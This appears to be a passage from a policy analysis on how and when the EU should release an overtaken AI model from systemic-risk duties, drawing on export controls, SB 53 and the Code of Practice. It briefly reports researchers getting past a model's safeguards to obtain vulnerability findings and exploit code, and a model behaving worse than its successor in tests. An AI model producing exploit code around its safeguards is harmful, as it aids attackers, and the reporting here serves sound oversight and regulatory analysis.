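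The State Department admitted gaps in the report but defended its conclusion, arguing that buyers could link many ordinary computers into a cluster, so a limit on single computers no longer achieved much. Commerce added that GAO itself had called the controls ineffective in 2000 for this reason. GAO replied that clusters were slower and harder to run, and cited a Defense Department analysis showing that clusters didn't match the best single computers.

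GAO made the stronger argument about evidence, though the State Department may well have been right that control was slipping away. For Model A, the Commission should ask for equivalents that already exist, because a forecast from a company that wants its duties lifted isn't enough. Checking equivalents should be easier for AI than it was for computers, since the Commission's testers can download a supposed equivalent and try it.

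### The foreign availability test

GAO judged the market by the foreign availability test in the Export Administration Act of 1979, which then governed these controls. An item met the test if buyers in the restricted countries could get it without restriction from sources outside the United States, at comparable quality and in large enough quantities to make the US control ineffective. China's own computers, for example, failed on quantity, quality and power.

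The Commerce Department was responsible for assessing foreign availability, but the president could lift a control without an assessment. Commerce made none before the 2002 increase. Officials told GAO that the industry had already made its case informally, and senior officials said the department lacked the resources to do one. By contrast, makers of semiconductor equipment gave Commerce proof that foreign competitors were selling to restricted destinations, and Commerce still rejected their case.

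A downloadable model meets the quantity part of this test because copies cost almost nothing. "Comparable quality" is harder to show, since it has to hold for each dangerous ability. For the EU, the main question about the source would be whether the Commission can enforce its rules against it, wherever the developer is based.

### A comparison with the best open-weight model

The United States briefly included a similar test in its rules for AI. In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued the AI Diffusion rule. The rule tightened controls on chips and introduced a control on the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than 10^26 operations, as Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* explains. Model A would have been below the threshold.

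A closed model above the threshold was still exempt if it was less powerful than the best model with published weights. According to the National Law Review, developers could ask BIS to classify the model or make this comparison themselves, though the article suggested that self-assessment might be difficult.

The exemption rests on the marginal-risk argument that a foreign buyer gains little from a closed model if a better one is free to download. It works like Goodman and colleagues' lower bound, and it adjusts when a stronger open model comes out, without an official having to raise a threshold.

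But the rule did not cap its threshold at the level of capability a dangerous task requires. Suppose the best open model scored 150 on a general test. A closed model that scored 148 would be exempt even if it were the best tool in the world for designing pathogens, and one that scored 152 would need a licence even if the extra two points helped nobody do harm. The comparison also gave foreign developers some control over US policy, because a Chinese company could free many American models from the licence requirement by publishing a stronger one.

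The comparison with open models was never tested in practice, because in May 2025, two days before most companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The department objected to the burden on companies and the damage to relations with other countries, but did not criticize the comparison.

### The two models withdrawn in June 2026

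On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The order gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic complained about this the day it was issued.

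Anthropic's defence was close to a foreign-availability argument. It found that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. This is good evidence about the behaviour in Amazon's report, but it doesn't cover everything the models can do. By Anthropic's own account, Mythos 5 was better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws.

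The department gave a different reason for lifting the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter seen by Reuters that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases.

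Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5, though it had fewer safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 June the government allowed a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers to use Mythos 5, while Fable 5 stayed restricted. The government evidently cared who would use a model as well as what it could do. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July.

The technology had not become outdated in those three weeks, so the case is no precedent for ending a model's systemic-risk status because newer models exist. It does show that an authority can lift a restriction when the developer accepts conditions and the authority keeps the power to act again. The Commission could end Model A's status on similar terms, for instance if its developer promised to keep reporting incidents. However, the AI Act has no clear procedure for such an agreement, and the Commission doesn't accept safeguards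 as grounds for exemption.

### From computers to models

Export controls are meant to keep technology away from certain people, so there is little reason to maintain them once those people can get it elsewhere. Article 55 has other purposes as well, so the two-bound method is a good guide to whether Model A's weights still need protection, but a poor one to whether its developer should report faults.

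Releasing a model from its duties is also easier to reverse if only its developer runs it. A government that raises an export limit too far can't get back the computers that companies have already sold, but Anthropic took two models offline worldwide as soon as it received the order. If the Commission released Model A by mistake, it could restore the duties while the developer still controlled every copy. Published weights, like exported computers, are harder to recall.

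By 2002, industry and government officials no longer considered MTOPS a valid measure of performance, but Commerce said the law required its use. The EU can partly avoid this problem because the Commission can add to or change the AI Act's compute threshold by delegated act, without new legislation.

The biggest difference is that a computer's speed is largely fixed at sale, while an AI model can become more useful for years. GAO did warn that buyers could add processors to some computers without the maker's knowledge, though it found no evidence that hostile countries had done so in breach of the controls. The 1998 Stanford study proposed judging each computer by the highest speed it could reach instead of its speed when sold. An engineer can work out that speed from the design, but nobody can work out how useful Model A could become, because that depends on tools and techniques that people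 haven't invented yet.

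## Expiry dates, fixed reviews and continuous assessment

Nobody can predict how dangerous Model A will be in two years, so any decision about its status is provisional and the law needs a way to revisit it. A *sunset clause* ends the status on a set date unless the regulator renews it. A fixed review requires the regulator to decide at set intervals whether the model keeps it. Under continuous assessment, an expert body monitors the model and acts when the evidence changes. Under the AI Act, reassessment instead depends on the developer requesting it, and only developers of designated models have that right.

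| Design | What starts the review | Who has to make the case | What happens if nobody acts | Which duties survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | A date | The regulator, for renewal | The status ends | None, unless the law names some |
| Fixed review | A date | Whichever side the law names | The status continues, unless the law says otherwise | All, until the decision |
| Continuous assessment | New evidence | The expert body | The status continues | Those the body chooses to keep |
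| Review on request | The developer's request | The developer | The status continues | All, until the decision |

An office with 36 evaluators will often fail to act, so what happens by default matters a great deal. If the office does nothing under a sunset clause, dangerous models lose their systemic-risk status along with harmless ones, while under fixed reviews or continuous assessment, every developer keeps paying to comply. A law with fixed reviews also has to specify what happens when a decision is late, or the first missed deadline will probably end in court.

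### What an expiry date does to incentives

A developer benefits when its duties expire, so it has little reason to seek renewal, unlike a driver whose licence has expired. To renew Model A's status, the Commission would have to show that the model is still dangerous, and the developer would hold most of the evidence. A slow answer to a request for information could save the developer a year of compliance costs.

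Lawmakers could pause the countdown to expiry until the developer submits a current evaluation. The developer would then pay for one last round of tests and would want to finish it quickly.

Legislators could also make the status renew automatically unless somebody ends it, as they did with the Commission's power to change the compute threshold, but that would hardly be a sunset clause.

Under a simple sunset clause, the developer and its customers know from the day of release when a model's systemic-risk status will end, and the regulator spends no time on models whose status it is willing to let expire. The clause also stops a model from keeping the status for as long as anyone uses it, which the AI Act now allows.

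### A 24-month expiry applied to Model A

A sensible rule would keep a model's systemic-risk status as long as the resulting duties are expected to prevent enough harm to justify their burden, not counting harm that would happen anyway.

Suppose that compliance costs Model A's developer €1 million a year and supervision costs the AI Office €200,000, which together make €100,000 a month. Suppose also that at release the duties lower the monthly probability of an incident costing €400 million by 0.2 percentage points. They then prevent €800,000 of expected harm a month. All these numbers are invented. If the benefit halves every h months as defences improve and equivalents spread, then after t months it is

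€800,000 × 2^(−t/h).

This falls to €100,000, the cost of the duties, when t = 3h. A 24-month expiry would end Model A's status on 1 March 2028, with these results:

| The benefit halves every | The duties stop being worth their cost after | The 24-month expiry is | Net loss from the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12 months | 12 months too late | €0.7 million |
| 8 months | 24 months | on time | None |
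| 12 months | 36 months | 12 months too early | €0.5 million |

In the first row, a year of unnecessary duties costs €1.2 million and prevents about €0.5 million of harm. In the last row, the developer and the AI Office save €1.2 million but fail to prevent about €1.7 million of harm. Both errors are fairly small because costs and benefits nearly cancel out around the break-even point. If danger declined this smoothly, a fixed date would work well enough and the exact month wouldn't matter much.

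The benefit of the duties may not fade smoothly. Suppose that in month 30 somebody builds a tool that makes Model A as dangerous as it was at release, and that the duties would again prevent €800,000 of harm a month. If they have already been lifted, each month without them costs a net €700,000 until somebody notices. Keeping useless duties can't cost more than €100,000 a month, unless they drive the developer to withdraw a model that people need, but there is no such limit on the cost of lifting duties too early.

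That is still not a reason to keep every old model in the class. Suppose ten models have been overtaken. Nine are harmless, and the duties prevent €800,000 of harm a month from the tenth. Keeping all ten in the class costs €1 million a month, so releasing them all would be better. Reviewing each one for €50,000 would be better still. The reviews would cost €500,000 once, and keeping only the dangerous model would gain €700,000 a month compared with releasing all ten, so the reviews would recover their cost in about three weeks. If they had a 30% chance of missing the dangerous model, recovering the cost would take about a month. If only one model in a hundred were dangerous, it would take about seven months even with perfect reviews, and a sunset clause would start to look reasonable.

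The figure for harm prevented is by far the least reliable. The arithmetic can help lawmakers choose a default, but it can't show that 24 months is right and 30 is wrong.

### Reviewing on a schedule or all the time

The Joint Research Centre study by Erben and colleagues compares ways of updating the compute threshold. It doesn't cover the status of individual models, so applying its findings to Model A goes beyond the study's scope, and some of them apply better than others.

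One option is a review once or twice a year, in which the regulator consults companies and technical experts. This leaves time to weigh the evidence, but developers know the dates and may arrange their training schedules and disclosures around them. The field may also change too much between reviews. Erben and colleagues calculate that with six months between reviews, the regulator would have to allow for a doubling of frontier training compute just to keep covering the same group of models.

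A developer could similarly game the review of a single model by holding back a new tool until the review is over. Model A would pass in its weaker form and become more capable a week later. To guard against this, the regulator could ask about the developer's plans for the model as well as its current abilities. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers already describe how they intend to develop a model further over the next six months.

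The alternative is continuous assessment by a scientific panel or a dedicated office. Erben and colleagues "gravitate towards" this option. A permanent staff would build expertise, notice trends that periodic reviews miss, and keep in regular contact with regulators abroad. However, companies could face assessments they hadn't planned for, and the approach needs a lot of institutional capacity.

In their executive summary, Erben and colleagues nevertheless recommend reviews twice a year, based on the number of models covered, recent gains in capability and evidence of better algorithms. Twice-yearly reviews are compatible with continuous monitoring if the same office does both, normally makes decisions on schedule and can call an early review. They also suggest emergency procedures for sudden breakthroughs and minimum periods between changes.

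Unsettling the market is less of a worry when changing an old model's status than when changing the threshold. A lower threshold can impose duties on a company halfway through a training run, but few developers would mind being unexpectedly released from theirs. The return of those duties could be disruptive, but a guarantee that they won't return for six months, except in an emergency, would give Model A's developer and customers most of the certainty they need.

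How often regulators should review a model's status depends partly on how many staff they have. Heim and Koessler want regulators to examine whether a compute threshold needs updating at least every couple of months, and more often if algorithms or chips improve faster. That schedule is easy enough for a single threshold. But for 77 models, the median forecast for the end of 2026, six checks a year would take 462 weeks of work if each took one evaluator a week, or about ten full-time evaluators. A yearly check would need fewer than two. US regulators re-examine non-bank companies they have designated as systemically important at least once a year, and that schedule seems more realistic for models too.

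Reviewing models only on request wastes the least effort, because reviewers only study models whose developers care about their status. But it favours companies with lawyers, and a small developer with a harmless old model may keep paying for compliance because it never files the request.

### Review dates already in law

The AI Act sets dates for reviewing the Act itself but none for reviewing individual models. Article 112, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to check the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses every year. By 2 August 2028, the Commission must evaluate how well the AI Office works, including whether the office has enough powers and resources. It must also report on the whole Act by 2 August 2029 and every four years after that.

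By August 2029, Model A will be almost three and a half years old. If the compute used for the largest training run keeps growing fivefold a year, it will by then be over 200 times what Model A used. The general report could recommend a rule for overtaken models, but its timetable is much too slow to serve as that rule.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has a faster review cycle. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, so Model A is well below the threshold. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions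 Code* gives no end date for this requirement.

SB 53 states the purpose of its definition more clearly than the AI Act does. The department has to consider how to update "frontier model" so that it applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", a standard that moves as the frontier advances. If the threshold rose to 10^27 operations, a model trained with 2×10^26 would drop out of the definition without anyone examining the model.

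The department must also consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify it. These are good criteria for a definition, but none of them covers how much harm an older model could still do.

The department's yearly report can only recommend changes, and the definitions stay as they are unless the Legislature changes them. California considered stronger versions of this review. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to update the bill's definition of a covered model by regulation every year, according to the California Legislature. An earlier draft of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered, but lawmakers replaced that power with the yearly report, according to a California Assembly analysis.

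Lawmakers foresaw the problem of older models. In the opening findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature accepts that models "behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that this may require additional legislation. Lawmakers would rather address that risk in a new law than broaden this one.

The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced further proposals in November, including state safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development and use, and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. None of these proposals would change the yearly review, but the shutdown power could still affect the choice between designs. Removing a model from its legal class too early does less damage if a regulator can stop any dangerous model, whatever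 its class, provided the regulator finds out in time and the weights aren't public.

### Fewer duties instead of none

The Code of Practice already lets developers do less for some models that keep the status. The text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute contains several such rules:

| If the model | the developer need not |
|---|---|
| is no longer among the developer's own most capable models on the market | update its report to the AI Office at least every six months |
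| is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk | bring in outside evaluators for that risk |
| is similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk | make the six-monthly updates or publish a summary of the report |
| is less capable than at least one downloadable model | meet the Code's security commitment |

The six-monthly rule compares a model with its own developer's products, so a rival's release makes no difference. If the developer of Model A releases a better model during Model A's second year, the regular updates for Model A can stop. A small company with nothing newer to sell stays under the rule, though it has the strongest claim to relief. However, no update is due if the model's abilities, behaviour and access to tools haven't changed since the last report, or if the developer will release a more capable model within a month.

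The developer must revise its report whenever it has reason to think its case for the model's safety has been seriously weakened, regardless of when the next review is due. A new tool, a serious incident involving a similar model or a much better testing method could each trigger this duty. For an overtaken model, the duty amounts to continuous assessment by the developer.

The "similarly safe or safer" rule comes closest to a legal test for overtaken models. The reference model must have passed a full risk assessment, with a report to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. The developer must also know the reference model in detail, which the Code assumes if the model is the developer's own. The model being compared with it must not pose materially different dangers. It must score no higher than the reference model on quick tests of general and dangerous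 abilities, and the developer must know of no other difference that makes it riskier.

Suppose Model A's developer releases a successor, Model B, which passes a full assessment, and Model A scores lower on every test. Model B can then probably serve as the reference for Model A. A rival's closed model could not, because Model A's developer can't inspect it. Thorough testing of Model B provides evidence about Model A, which is a better reason for relief than Model A's lower rank.

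Lower capability doesn't always mean lower risk, because a less capable model can behave worse than its successor, as Mythos 5 did in Anthropic's tests. The Code therefore takes known differences in behaviour and safeguards into account. It requires a full assessment of reference models, but exempts those from before July 2025 unless someone has reasonable grounds to think their risks are unacceptable. If a model later stops qualifying as a reference, the developer has six months to find another or do all the work it had skipped.

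The security exemption follows the logic of the old computer export controls. But it has the same weakness as the US rule that compared closed models with the best open one, because it is based on capabilities in general rather than on each danger separately. Where the exemption doesn't apply, the duty continues until the developer publishes Model A's weights or securely deletes them, even if it stops selling the model.

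None of these rules ends the duty to report incidents. A developer has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

The Code can adjust how much work the duties involve, but lawmakers would have to create a middle category if they wanted overtaken models to keep only the incident reporting and security duties. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found security measures in nearly all the frontier AI frameworks it examined and incident reporting in many. Large developers will therefore need systems for both, and covering one more old model should cost them little.

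The earlier example shows how a middle category could help. Suppose the €100,000 a month consists of €80,000 for testing and reducing risks and €20,000 for incident reporting and security, and each part prevents €400,000 of harm a month at release. If both benefits halve every eight months, testing and risk reduction stop being worth their cost after about 19 months, but reporting and security remain worthwhile for about 35. A single expiry date at 24 months would end testing and risk reduction about five months too late, and reporting and security almost a year too early.

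Under this package, incident reports arrive after the harm, and security measures don't stop a paying customer from misusing the model. That may be acceptable for a popular chatbot whose faults could affect many businesses, but testing is the last duty a regulator should drop for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. The Code requires each model's safety report to state the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's case for the model's safety would no longer hold. As a partial remedy, the law could release Model A from regular testing and resume testing if one of those conditions occurred.

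### Duties on the developer instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), proposes regulating companies rather than models, which would avoid most of these decisions. Its sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced general AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The figure is only an illustration.

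Such a company might have to disclose at regular intervals whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or deploying. Model A would be covered in its fifth year as well as its first, and nobody would have to decide whether it was still at the frontier or whether "Model A.5" was a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect the trigger to need fewer updates, because the group of leading companies changes more slowly than their products.

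Danger can come from a combination of models. A company might have a powerful agent that has no information on making pathogens and a much weaker model that does. Either might be fairly safe alone. If the weaker model had lost its systemic-risk status because it was out of date, the regulator would be monitoring only the agent.

If finding a dangerous property triggers regulation, developers have a reason not to look for one. They have the same reason if a review ends Model A's regulation when tests show no dangerous properties. A company that remains regulated whatever it finds has less to gain by not looking.

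Companies might try to split their spending among subsidiaries so that each stays below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan seem right to reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that the attempt would be obvious with so few developers at the frontier.

Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to dangerous models from companies below the spending threshold. If models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, rules for the biggest spenders would still be necessary but might not be enough. The two discuss a separate regime for smaller developers, as long as there aren't too many, and heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

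Others doubt that company size is the right test. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) cautioned against thresholds based on properties of the developer, such as its number of employees, which "may inadvertently ignore key players" (as quoted in the Open Legal Blog Archive). LawAI, a legal research institute, also prefers compute thresholds for now, combined with other measures. It expects every threshold to become obsolete, so it wants definitions that lawmakers can update quickly and easily.

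A pure spending test is a problem for ageing models because a developer can shrink while its product stays popular. Suppose Model A's developer stops competing at the frontier, cuts its research budget from $2 billion to $200 million and relies on income from Model A's 20 million users. Its duties under the test would end about a year later, though neither the model nor its reach had changed. The same could happen if it sold Model A to a small hosting company.

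A mixed trigger would close part of this gap. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a law that covers all the risky activities of any developer that has trained at least one model above a compute threshold. The developer would stay covered even if its budget later fell or rivals released new models. They see this as a sensible intermediate step, although it brings back some of the problems of measuring compute.

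SB 53 already combines the two approaches. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large" frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. Only large developers must publish a safety framework. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) treats which companies to cover as a question California still has to work out, and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Under the current definitions, a developer whose annual revenue fell from $600 million to $400 million would leave the large group the following year, regardless of what its old models could do.
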